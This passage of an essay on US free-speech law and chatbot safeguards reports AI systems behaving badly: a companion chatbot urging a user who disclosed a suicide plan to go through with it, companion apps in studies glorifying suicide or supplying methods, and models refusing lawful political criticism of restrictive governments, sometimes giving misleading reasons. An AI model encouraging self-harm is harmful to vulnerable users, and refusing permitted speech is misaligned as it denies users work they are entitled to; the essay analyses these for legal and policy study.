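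The order is not a clear sign that xAI will win, although an appeals court normally considers the strength of a case before granting such a request. Eight months earlier, the same court let Minnesota keep enforcing its ban on election deepfakes because a legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In xAI's case, the judges may have thought that the three-month wait was reasonable, that the First Amendment claim was strong, or both.

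The order's reach is also uncertain. News reports described the law as on hold, but xAI had originally asked the court to bar enforcement only against xAI. If the appeals court granted only that, specialist nudification apps are still bound by the law.

The state has asked Frank to dismiss the case. He paused that request on 1 September, according to AI Challenge Watch's online record of the lawsuit, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. No court has yet decided the merits.

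In August the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest in xAI's suit, which let it address the court without joining xAI as a plaintiff. The statement compared Minnesota's law with federal laws against the same kind of harm, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026). The federal government had itself sued Minnesota over another law from the same legislative session, a ban on prediction markets.

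### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Minnesota wrote its rule in advance, but a court can also put pressure on a developer after the fact by ordering it to pay damages for a chatbot's output. The First Amendment applies to these awards too, because the court enforcing them is part of the government. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots, including one modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In its motion to dismiss, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because the public has a right to receive speech, whatever produces it. It cited older cases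 in which courts had rejected attempts to blame suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the suit proceed in May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, which Minnesota says xAI cannot do. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed, so a missing age check could count as a product defect.

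Minnesota's brief cites the decision for this last point but omits how much Conway left open. She ruled only that the company had not yet shown that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and better arguments or evidence might have changed her mind. In January 2026, before any higher court had reviewed the ruling, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. One trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts, so the question remains open for the next developer that raises the defence.

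### Corbin Barthold and the view that output is speech

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech group, thought Conway had made a serious mistake. In 2025 it filed a brief urging immediate review of her decision, arguing that AI-generated speech is still speech. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer known for his work at the policy group TechFreedom, has also argued that a model's output is speech.

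This view does not depend on a chatbot having rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights to assert, even though the foreign governments that printed it did not. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court added that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on who or what its source is. A reader who asks a chatbot to explain both sides of a war has the same interest in the answer as those Americans had in the foreign propaganda.

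People also shape the output, since developers choose the training data and write rules about tone and subject, and users write the prompts. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson gave some weight to the developer's rights but thought the users' rights to listen and to speak probably mattered more. That seems right, because no employee at Character Technologies chose the words that Setzer read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has also doubted whether a company expresses anything when it leaves a decision to an AI tool, a doubt that does not apply to the person who asked the question.

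Conway's reluctance is hard to defend if it means a chatbot's essay on tax policy might have no protection. Under that rule, a state could forbid chatbots from criticising its governor. Her caution makes more sense as a refusal to settle such a broad question at the start of a case about a child's death.

Even if a model's output counts as speech, the law can restrict some of it, as it does with human speech. A Minnesota case about suicide may show where courts would draw the line. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could not make it a crime merely to encourage or advise suicide. It could punish someone for assisting a suicide, even when the assistance consisted only of words, such as instructions in a method. If courts treated chatbots the same way, a law could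 stop a model from supplying methods to a suicidal user, but a broad ban on encouraging remarks would be hard to defend. Courts might allow broader restrictions where the user is a child, or where a company sells the conversation as a product.

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it. California's crisis-referral rule for companion chatbots compels speech, so it raises a different question from a duty to remove words. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded abortion. But courts have been more tolerant of purely factual and uncontroversial notices about a business's own services. A helpline number is for somebody else's service, but it is factual and few people would find it controversial, so a developer seems unlikely to choose this rule to challenge.

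### What a right against compulsion leaves open

These arguments all concern what a government may require, not what a developer should do when no law applies, as was the case when Al Nowatzki asked Glimpse AI for a crisis message. The Supreme Court regularly protects speech that it does not admire. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it ruled for a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral with abusive signs, though it called the picketing "certainly hurtful" and said its contribution to public debate might be negligible. The soldier's father had good reason to think the picketing was wrong even though the church had a right to do it.

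The First Amendment also protects a developer that decides to restrict its model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in its own expression when it chooses which posts to carry in its main feeds. If a model's output is the developer's speech, refusing to generate a fake nude of a stranger is also an editorial choice that the state must respect. The developer is then protected whether or not it fixes a harmful output, so a company that cites the First Amendment for leaving one alone hasn't explained why it chose to do so.

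xAI could persuade the courts that HF 1606 is overbroad, content-based and unfair to careful companies, and Minnesota would have to write a narrower law. xAI would still have to decide what Grok should do when someone uploads a photograph of a classmate.

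## The case that safeguards are product design, not censorship

Many critics of companies such as xAI and Glimpse AI think the free-speech argument fails even before a court considers any statute. They regard a safeguard as part of the product, like the guard on a circular saw, and leaving it out as a design decision for which the maker is responsible. To defend this view, they have to show that safeguards restrict little of anyone's speech and that ordinary product liability law can apply to a product made of words.

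### The model's own speech

Glimpse AI treated its model as the speaker when it told Al Nowatzki that it did not want to censor the AI's "language and thoughts". Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, considers whether a chatbot could have a right to free speech and finds the case weak. He discusses an argument by philosophers John Basl and Joseph Bowen that only a being with well-being can hold rights, only a conscious being has well-being, and AI is not conscious. The last premise is uncertain because experts disagree about what consciousness requires. Brown allows that there may be reason to grant AI some rights just in case.

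Even then, a right to free speech would not follow. People need that right partly because they can stand by what they have said or take it back. Garvey, a legal scholar, objects that people often speak from unconscious emotion, so the difference between human and machine speech is smaller than it looks. Brown replies that people can endorse or reject their words even when they don't do so, and he doubts that a chatbot can. He also cites Butlin and Viebahn, who argue that a chatbot cannot assert anything because nobody can hold it to account. Users can stop believing a chatbot, but that does not harm it, just as it would not harm a faulty thermometer.

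Glimpse AI shaped its Nomi characters' replies through training and instructions, and it later gave every Nomi a hidden instruction to reject the encouragement of self-harm. It is hard to say whether the replies before or after that instruction were the model's real thoughts. A company that sincerely believed its model had thoughts would also have to explain why it sells them as companionship and changes them whenever it retrains the model, not just why it filters them.

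A machine without rights can still matter to free speech because of the people who use it. In a discussion published by FIRE, one speaker predicted that all nine Supreme Court justices would deny First Amendment rights to machines, and explained that freedom of the press means that "Ben Franklin is free to operate the press".

### What users stand to lose

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) agrees that AI programs seem to have "no self to express" and bases its argument mainly on users' rights. Readers can have a right to a text even if its source has no rights. Courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights, but a ban on Aristotle would still violate the rights of people who want to read him.

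Users also speak with the model's help, for instance when they publish an article they drafted with it. Volokh and colleagues compare this to filming the police, which several federal appeals courts protect because the recording helps people tell others what happened. But unlike someone filming, who chooses the scene, someone writing a prompt cannot fully predict the reply. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers this objection by comparing burning a flag in protest, which is expression, with accidentally dropping one into a fire, which is not. It concludes that a user's speech still counts as speech when the tool is unpredictable. That seems right for someone who reads the result and decides to publish it, but it hardly covers an unrequested message that arrives overnight.

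Peter Salib argues in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) that if courts gave model output constitutional protection, the consequences for lawmaking could be dire, because legislators are already proposing safety rules for powerful models.

Without going as far as Salib, the critics can accept that users have a right to receive information and still deny that a developer's safeguard violates it. As Brown points out, a chatbot's refusal does not stop anyone from asking a question or addressing an audience. The user loses only the answer. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government refused entry to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear. The Supreme Court recognised that the academics' First Amendment interests were at stake but upheld the government's decision. If Mandel had declined the invitation himself, his audience would have been disappointed,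 but nobody would have censored them. A developer that decides its chatbot will not discuss suicide methods is in much the same position as a speaker who declines.

The comparison is limited because Mandel was one lecturer among many, while a few companies answer questions for hundreds of millions of people. Some philosophers Brown discusses think a company that controls a public forum has a moral duty to respect free expression there. If that duty extends to chatbots, users have a fair complaint when a dominant developer blocks a whole subject. They have much less reason to complain about a crisis message, which doesn't remove any answers. Nowatzki, the only human listener in his conversations with Nomi, had asked for such a message.

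The interest in receiving information doesn't always count against regulation either. Brown draws on the philosopher Marciel, who grounds the right to information in citizens' need to be well informed. One could read this as a reason for governments to leave chatbots alone, but also as a reason to stop chatbots from spreading falsehoods. The second reading is risky because it would let officials decide which answers inform people properly.

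### The developer's choice to restrict

Volokh and colleagues find the developer's own claim harder to judge. Developers choose the training data and use human feedback to favour some answers over others, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets an editorial policy. But nobody at the company has written, or even seen, most of what the model produces. The legal scholar Dan Burk has compared such output to patterns in clouds, where people see meaning that nobody put there. Volokh and colleagues think this may go too far, because developers build models to produce content that people understand.

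A developer has a better claim to its deliberate refusals as its own speech than to the rest of the output. At Glimpse AI, for example, somebody decided to add the instruction against encouraging self-harm. Brown thinks the Supreme Court's reasoning about social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* arguably covers such decisions too. If it does, a company that restricts its chatbot is exercising its freedom of speech.

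Brown also gives a reason to doubt that guardrails are expressive. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled for a student who had hung an American flag upside down with a peace symbol taped to it. Lawyers have since taken the case to mean that conduct is expressive only if someone intends it to convey a message that an audience would probably understand. Users may see no more of a message in a guardrail that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual than they see in a spam filter. If so, the guardrail is an ordinary product feature. The company would then have a weaker defence against a state order to remove it, but no better reason to call it censorship.

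### What makes a design defective

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products. A bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the plan. A design defect is in the plan itself and affects every unit. According to the American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person usually must describe the alternative and show that the manufacturer could have adopted it at an acceptable cost without ruining the product.

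Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this kind of weighing in a 1947 negligence case about a barge that broke loose. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Applied to a design, the formula makes it unreasonable to leave out the alternative when

B < ΔP × L

where B is the burden of the alternative, ΔP is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss.

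Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis message costs $50,000 a year to build and maintain, and that preventing a death is worth $10 million. The message is then worth its cost if it prevents one death every 200 years. The burden also includes whatever users lose, but few lose much when a phone number appears beside an answer.

Nowatzki's larger request, a "hard stop" whenever suicide came up, does worse on this test because it would burden everyone with a good reason to discuss suicide and might put some of them in more danger. A court could therefore find that Nomi was defective because it lacked a crisis message and still reject the hard stop. Under product law, courts can judge each patch separately, which is harder to do when patches are called "censorship."

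California's rule is more favourable to injured people. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This matters for OpenAI because the courts have combined many of the private suits against it into a single California proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

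### A chatbot that urges self-harm after a warning

Nowatzki could not have won damages for an injury, because he was testing the chatbot and came to no harm. But suppose a user kills himself after a companion chatbot urges him to, months after its maker received a ticket like Nowatzki's. The user's family would first have to persuade the court to treat the chatbot as a product, as the judge in *Garcia* did for claims about an app's design.

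After the ticket, the company could not plausibly call the danger unforeseeable. The family could also point to alternative designs, including a crisis message, an instruction against encouraging suicide and a filter on replies. If the company added one of these after the death, federal evidence rules would not let the family use the change to prove that the earlier design was defective, because that might discourage companies from making repairs. But if the company claimed that the change had not been feasible, the family could use it to show that it was.

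Causation would be much harder to prove. A suicide usually has many causes, and the family would need evidence that a phone number would probably have saved their relative. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help, so his parents need to show that a stronger safeguard was reasonable and would have helped. A family whose relative received detailed instructions or repeated encouragement from a chatbot has a more direct argument, because the alternative design would have removed the output the family blames.

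The warning matters more for a hosted chatbot than for most products. A company that learns of a danger in saws it has already sold may have to warn their owners, but courts seldom require it to find and modify them all. Glimpse AI was still supplying Nomi after it received the ticket and could change the chatbot at any time. If a company keeps supplying a dangerous design after a clear warning, a jury may also award punitive damages, which punish conscious disregard for safety.

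Eight state attorneys general tried a different approach on 14 October 2026, when they sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, including in its age ratings of 12+ and 13+. OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The accusation concerns what OpenAI told customers, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But this approach works best against companies that promise safety. Glimpse AI advertised Nomi as "unfiltered and uncensored", so users could hardly say it had misled them about the lack of filters.

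### Laws for companion chatbots

Legislators have begun to write specific duties into law instead of waiting for courts to develop them case by case. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so the law may also cover a general-purpose chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have the crisis protocol, publish details of it, and tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

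New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and for referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours, although the opening notice need not appear more than once a day (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The state attorney general, Letitia James, can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). She spoke of "unsafe AI products" when she promised to hold companies to account (WSHU, 2025). Neither state appears to have announced an enforcement action under its law.

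California went further on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that it replaces SB 243's rules for minors and takes effect in January 2027, with most duties starting that July. An operator must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. An operator that admits minors must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot, submit to independent audits, and turn off lasting memory and push notifications by default. When it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

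Twelve states had passed companion bot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in Hawaii, New York and California are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's will restrict "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, including attempts to build romantic bonds and requests for purchases that supposedly keep the relationship going (IAPP, *A View from DC*).

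The bankruptcy of Character.AI's developer shows why legislators might not want to rely on voluntary safeguards. The company had restricted minors' access to some features, but 40 attorneys general warned in October 2026 that a buyer could lift those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A legal duty would bind the new owner too, whatever its views on safety or free speech.

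### When the design consists of words

Defenders of free speech reply that almost any choice of words can be called design. A newspaper's editorial policy is a design for producing articles, and a novelist designs a plot. If a court may find a chatbot defective because it is too agreeable, another court might find one defective because it is too conservative. Brown imagines a government that considers chatbots too liberal and therefore orders AI companies to present diverse political views. Officials could describe that order as a rule about product quality, but it would still control political speech.

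This reply defeats the simple view that nothing in a product's design is speech, but it has less force against claims that do not depend on what the words mean. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The case concerned a statute that shields websites from liability for other people's posts, not the First Amendment, but it shows how a plaintiff can object to a feature without objecting to a message. A missing age check is a defect of this kind, as is a setting that messages users while they are away.

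Nobody can identify the defect in a chatbot's encouragement of suicide, or a violation of Washington's rule on romantic bonds, without reading the words. Critics therefore have to defend these restrictions as restrictions on speech, either by relying on an exception or by showing that the rule is narrow enough. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that AI output probably has broad protection but remains subject to existing exceptions, such as defamation. The free-speech objection does not apply to a company that fixes the output voluntarily, since no court or legislature has restricted anything.

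### Liability and lawful conversation

Another worry is that the threat of damages will make companies suppress lawful conversation. A chatbot maker earns very little from one candid conversation about grief, but it could lose millions if a jury connects a similar one to a death. The jury will hear from the dead person's family but probably not from users whom such conversations helped. The company may find it cheapest to block the whole subject.

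California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a version of this worry in October 2025, when he signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reported Newsom's objection that the bill was so broad it might in effect ban children from using chatbots. His worry was reasonable, because no developer can show that a model will never produce a harmful reply.

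The worry is weaker when the law specifies which precautions a company must take. An operator can add a crisis referral and publish its protocol without guaranteeing that every conversation ends well. Legislators amended the Adam's Law bill to add a duty to ensure that chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors, then removed that duty before the bill became law, according to successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026). The final law relies on assessments, audits and specific protections, although a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can still sue.

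Specific duties can also push companies towards restriction. Under Adam's Law, an operator that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of the new obligations. OpenAI can afford audits, but a small company like Glimpse AI may find it cheaper to turn teenagers away. That would take a bad product away from some of them and a helpful one from others. SB 243 is also ambiguous, because it requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". A cautious operator might apply those words to a novelist's scene about suicide as well as to encouragement of it. New York's wording focuses on detecting and addressing what the user expresses, so it gives operators less reason to block fiction.

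### Books with dangerous content

The reply best supported by precedent is that courts generally protect books even when their contents lead to injury. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product or to make the publisher check them. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), another court overturned a damages award against a magazine over the death of a 14-year-old who had apparently been imitating a practice described in an article. Courts feared that publishers would otherwise avoid any subject that might lead a reader to harm.

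These cases offer considerable protection to a chatbot that answers general questions. If it is wrong about which mushrooms are safe, it is doing much the same thing as the encyclopedia. But the *Winter* court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. A court could treat a model that gives a user directions for a particular task like a book or like a product.

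Publishers do not have complete immunity either. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A chatbot company would not concede that, and a support ticket shows only that the company knew of a danger, which falls far short of intending the harm.

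Older California cases about broadcasting and music provide a closer comparison. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to listeners who found a disc jockey as he drove around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver, and the state's Supreme Court upheld damages against the station despite its First Amendment defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by parents over an Ozzy Osbourne song, noting that Osbourne had recorded it years earlier and had not urged any particular listener to act in real time.

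A companion chatbot is closer to the radio station than to the song in this respect. It replies to one person, based on what that person has just written. An author cannot know that a particular reader is suicidal or rewrite the book for him. Nowatzki told the chatbot that he planned to kill himself, and the next morning it sent him a message telling him to go through with it.

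## What safeguards prevent and what they block

The dispute between Glimpse AI and its critics is partly about facts. A company that calls a safeguard censorship assumes that the safeguard blocks a lot of speech, while its critics assume that it prevents a lot of harm. Neither side usually offers numbers. Some effects are easy to observe, such as the sharp fall in the number of images after X limited image generation through Grok's account in January 2026. The effect of a crisis message cannot be observed this way, because nobody can identify the people who would have died without it. Researchers instead mainly measure how chatbots reply to people who talk about suicide and how often they reject harmless requests.

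### How chatbots answer people in crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared how two companion apps (Character.AI and Replika) and four general chatbots (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) respond to a suicidal user. The researchers, most of whom work for a Singapore government agency, had a language model play six users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. The user had thoughts of suicide in half of the 960 conversations and a definite plan in the other half. A second model, GPT-5.4, marked nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the transcripts, such as supplying a method, shaming the user or playing down the danger.

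At least five instances of harmful behaviour occurred in 10% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 17% with GPT-5.5, 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77% with Replika and 83% with Grok. The rates for three Character.AI characters were between 85% and 92.5%, with the highest for a character presented as a therapist. Coverage of crisis referral, the measure Al Nowatzki had asked Glimpse AI for, was 82.9% among the general chatbots and 5.4% among the companion apps.

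A chatbot could recognise the danger and still respond badly. Grok judged the user's risk correctly in 85% of its conversations, yet all its conversations with users who had a suicide plan reached the five-instance threshold. In 170 of the 240 conversations between companion apps and such users, the app glorified suicide, encouraged the user to go ahead or supplied a method. GPT-5.5, by contrast, did better when the danger was explicit.

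These results show that a widely used chatbot can avoid most of this behaviour, but not which safeguard is responsible. The products differ in training, instructions and purpose, and Liao and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate the effects of these differences. The grading also has weaknesses. An OpenAI model graded OpenAI's own chatbot, and the six experts reviewed the grading scheme's definitions but not its verdicts on the transcripts. Two of them disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when users had a plan. Still, grader bias is unlikely to explain a gap between 10% and 90%, and another company's model scored best.

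Even the best models made mistakes. Nearly half of the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 contained at least one harmful behaviour.

A smaller study, *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), helps explain what goes wrong on companion apps. It collected 1,586 exchanges between simulated users and Character.AI and classified 35.7% of the replies as harmful. The share was 60.3% when the chatbot was agreeable, supporting and mirroring a user who had expressed a risky intention.

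This finding supports Glimpse AI's claim that "simple word blocks" are a crude remedy, since a chatbot can endorse a terrible plan in ordinary words. But it weakens the company's case for teaching its model to listen and care instead, because a chatbot must also disagree with users at times. In the Singapore test, companion apps did a fair amount of patient, nonjudgmental listening but failed to direct people to help.

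The problem extends beyond the best-known apps. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the research, cites a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. The review concluded that results depend on whether developers design for clinical use, not on the underlying technology.

### What OpenAI's changes achieved

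OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, planning or intent. The company cautioned that because these events are so rare, a small change in method can alter the estimates considerably.

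The company had also retrained GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards became 65% less frequent in ordinary use. The share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% in a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the retrained model than from GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine lawsuit.

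These are large improvements, and OpenAI made them within about two months, since the 65% is measured against the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August. A developer that calls such output unavoidable in language models would have trouble explaining them. But OpenAI assessed the replies itself, using its own definition of a good reply. The 65% also does not distinguish between replies that fell short by leaving out a suggestion to seek help and those that described a method. There is no settled professional standard to use instead, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

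OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company's systems let through content they should have blocked, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI also said it was working to keep its protections reliable in long conversations. By October 2025, it reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations.

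OpenAI's October figures did not include how many harmless conversations the retraining had made worse. The company offered some evidence later, when it introduced the safety notes that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next. In internal tests, OpenAI found that replies in everyday chats remained "broadly comparable" and that users had no meaningful preference for either version. This suggests that most people lost little, but it doesn't show how the notes affected the few who most need frank answers, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

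### People who say a companion helped them

Any count of harms has to allow for people whom an unrestricted conversation may have helped. The best-known evidence is still the Replika survey by Maples and colleagues, in which about 30 students said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students surveyed were lonelier than typical students but felt well supported by others. Many used Replika as both a friend and a therapist.

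Thirty such reports deserve attention, because people often know what got them through a bad night and an outsider has no good reason to dismiss all of them. But the survey relied on self-report, had no comparison group, and could not include anyone who had died. If Replika had made matters worse for some students, the worst affected would have been the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

The survey and the Singapore test can both be right about Replika. The app may comfort many lonely people and still respond dangerously to someone with a plan. The version in the survey also ran on GPT-3, a much older model. Nothing in the survey suggests that the comfort depended on the dangerous replies, so a developer could try to remove those replies and keep the rest, as long as it does not repeat Luka's 2023 mistake of changing everyone's companion overnight.

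### Whether a reply caused a death

If a man kills himself after a chatbot encourages him to, we can't know whether the chatbot caused his death, because we can't observe what he would have done after a different reply. If about a million people a week discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT, some of them will die whatever the chatbot writes. Someone who sees a helpline number and survives might also have survived without it.

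The crisis tests cannot settle the question, because a simulated user cannot come to harm. They measure dangerous replies, and nobody knows how many deaths follow from a given number of those. OpenAI's 65% figure has the same limitation, so we cannot infer from it that the company prevented 65% of the suicides connected with ChatGPT, or any particular number.

A randomised trial gets round this problem by assigning people to different versions at random, so that a difference in outcomes probably comes from the version. One such trial of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found a moderate reduction in symptoms of depression after two weeks. Deaths are far too rare for a trial like this to detect a difference in them, and nobody could ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage them. A company could ethically compare two wordings of a crisis message and count how many people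 contacted a helpline. The annual reports that California will require from July 2027 will count referrals, which is useful, but the count won't distinguish referrals that nobody follows up from those that save lives.

A transcript can still show that a reply was dangerous. A model that gives a method to someone with a plan increases the danger, even if the person never uses it. How many deaths such replies cause is uncertain, and this uncertainty applies equally to claims that a safeguard has saved lives and claims that people have died for lack of one.

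### Refusals to criticise governments

Evidence of lost speech is easier to collect, because a researcher can send a model a lawful request and see whether it complies. The most worrying example is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded through a trust. In March 2026, the Board sent seven requests to ten models from six developers, including one Meta model, and collected 13,524 responses.

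Two of the requests asked for political criticism. One told the model that there was a protest in a certain place and asked for a flyer criticising a leader, an institution or the government there. The other asked for a satirical limerick. The Board chose five places that actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models, as the rates for eight of them show:

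| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board sent its requests from Australia, where it is legal to make flyers criticising political leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and all five against the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. In the Saudi case, it wrote that it could not criticise "any other specific political leader" either, yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarch when it refused a flyer about the Thai king. The Board warned that a model's stated reasons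 do not reliably show why it refused.

One possible explanation is a misplaced concern for safety, since protesting in Riyadh is much more dangerous than protesting in London. The Board also asked the models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When the models answered no, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk if the government was restrictive, compared with 12% if it was permissive. If this explanation is correct, a measure meant to protect users is hindering protest against restrictive governments, even by people who face little of that risk, such as someone in Brisbane who wants a flyer about Saudi Arabia.

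Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Restrictive laws cannot explain that difference. The model may have refused more often because the subject is sensitive.

These refusals do not seem necessary to prevent harm. The Board also asked for material that justified violence against the same leaders and institutions, or depicted or endorsed it in satire. Gemini 3 Pro refused 96% of those requests, but only 1% of the requests for ordinary criticism in permissive places. It could evidently distinguish criticism from violence when the subject was Trump, so its developer has reason to expect it can do the same when the subject is the king of Thailand.

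The Board tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' optional content filters switched off, so users of the finished chatbots may see different results. It could not tell whether anyone had intended the refusals. Some political slant comes from the training text rather than any safeguard. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in which ChatGPT, asked in English whether China is a democracy, answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese said that depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots' answers.

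*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate political refusals from safety refusals. It removes the request from politically sensitive prompts and asks each model only whether it can answer questions about the topics. Since this question asks for nothing harmful, the paper counts a refusal as censorship, and it finds such refusals in most of the seven models tested. The test is clever, but calling these refusals censorship goes too far, because a crude safety measure could make a model avoid a topic without anyone having meant to suppress political views.

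### Refusals on social issues

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked over time how often models refused to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, from gun policy to religion. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% overall, but about 31% of the pages on subjects that are sensitive in China. GPT-5 refused 0.4% of those pages.

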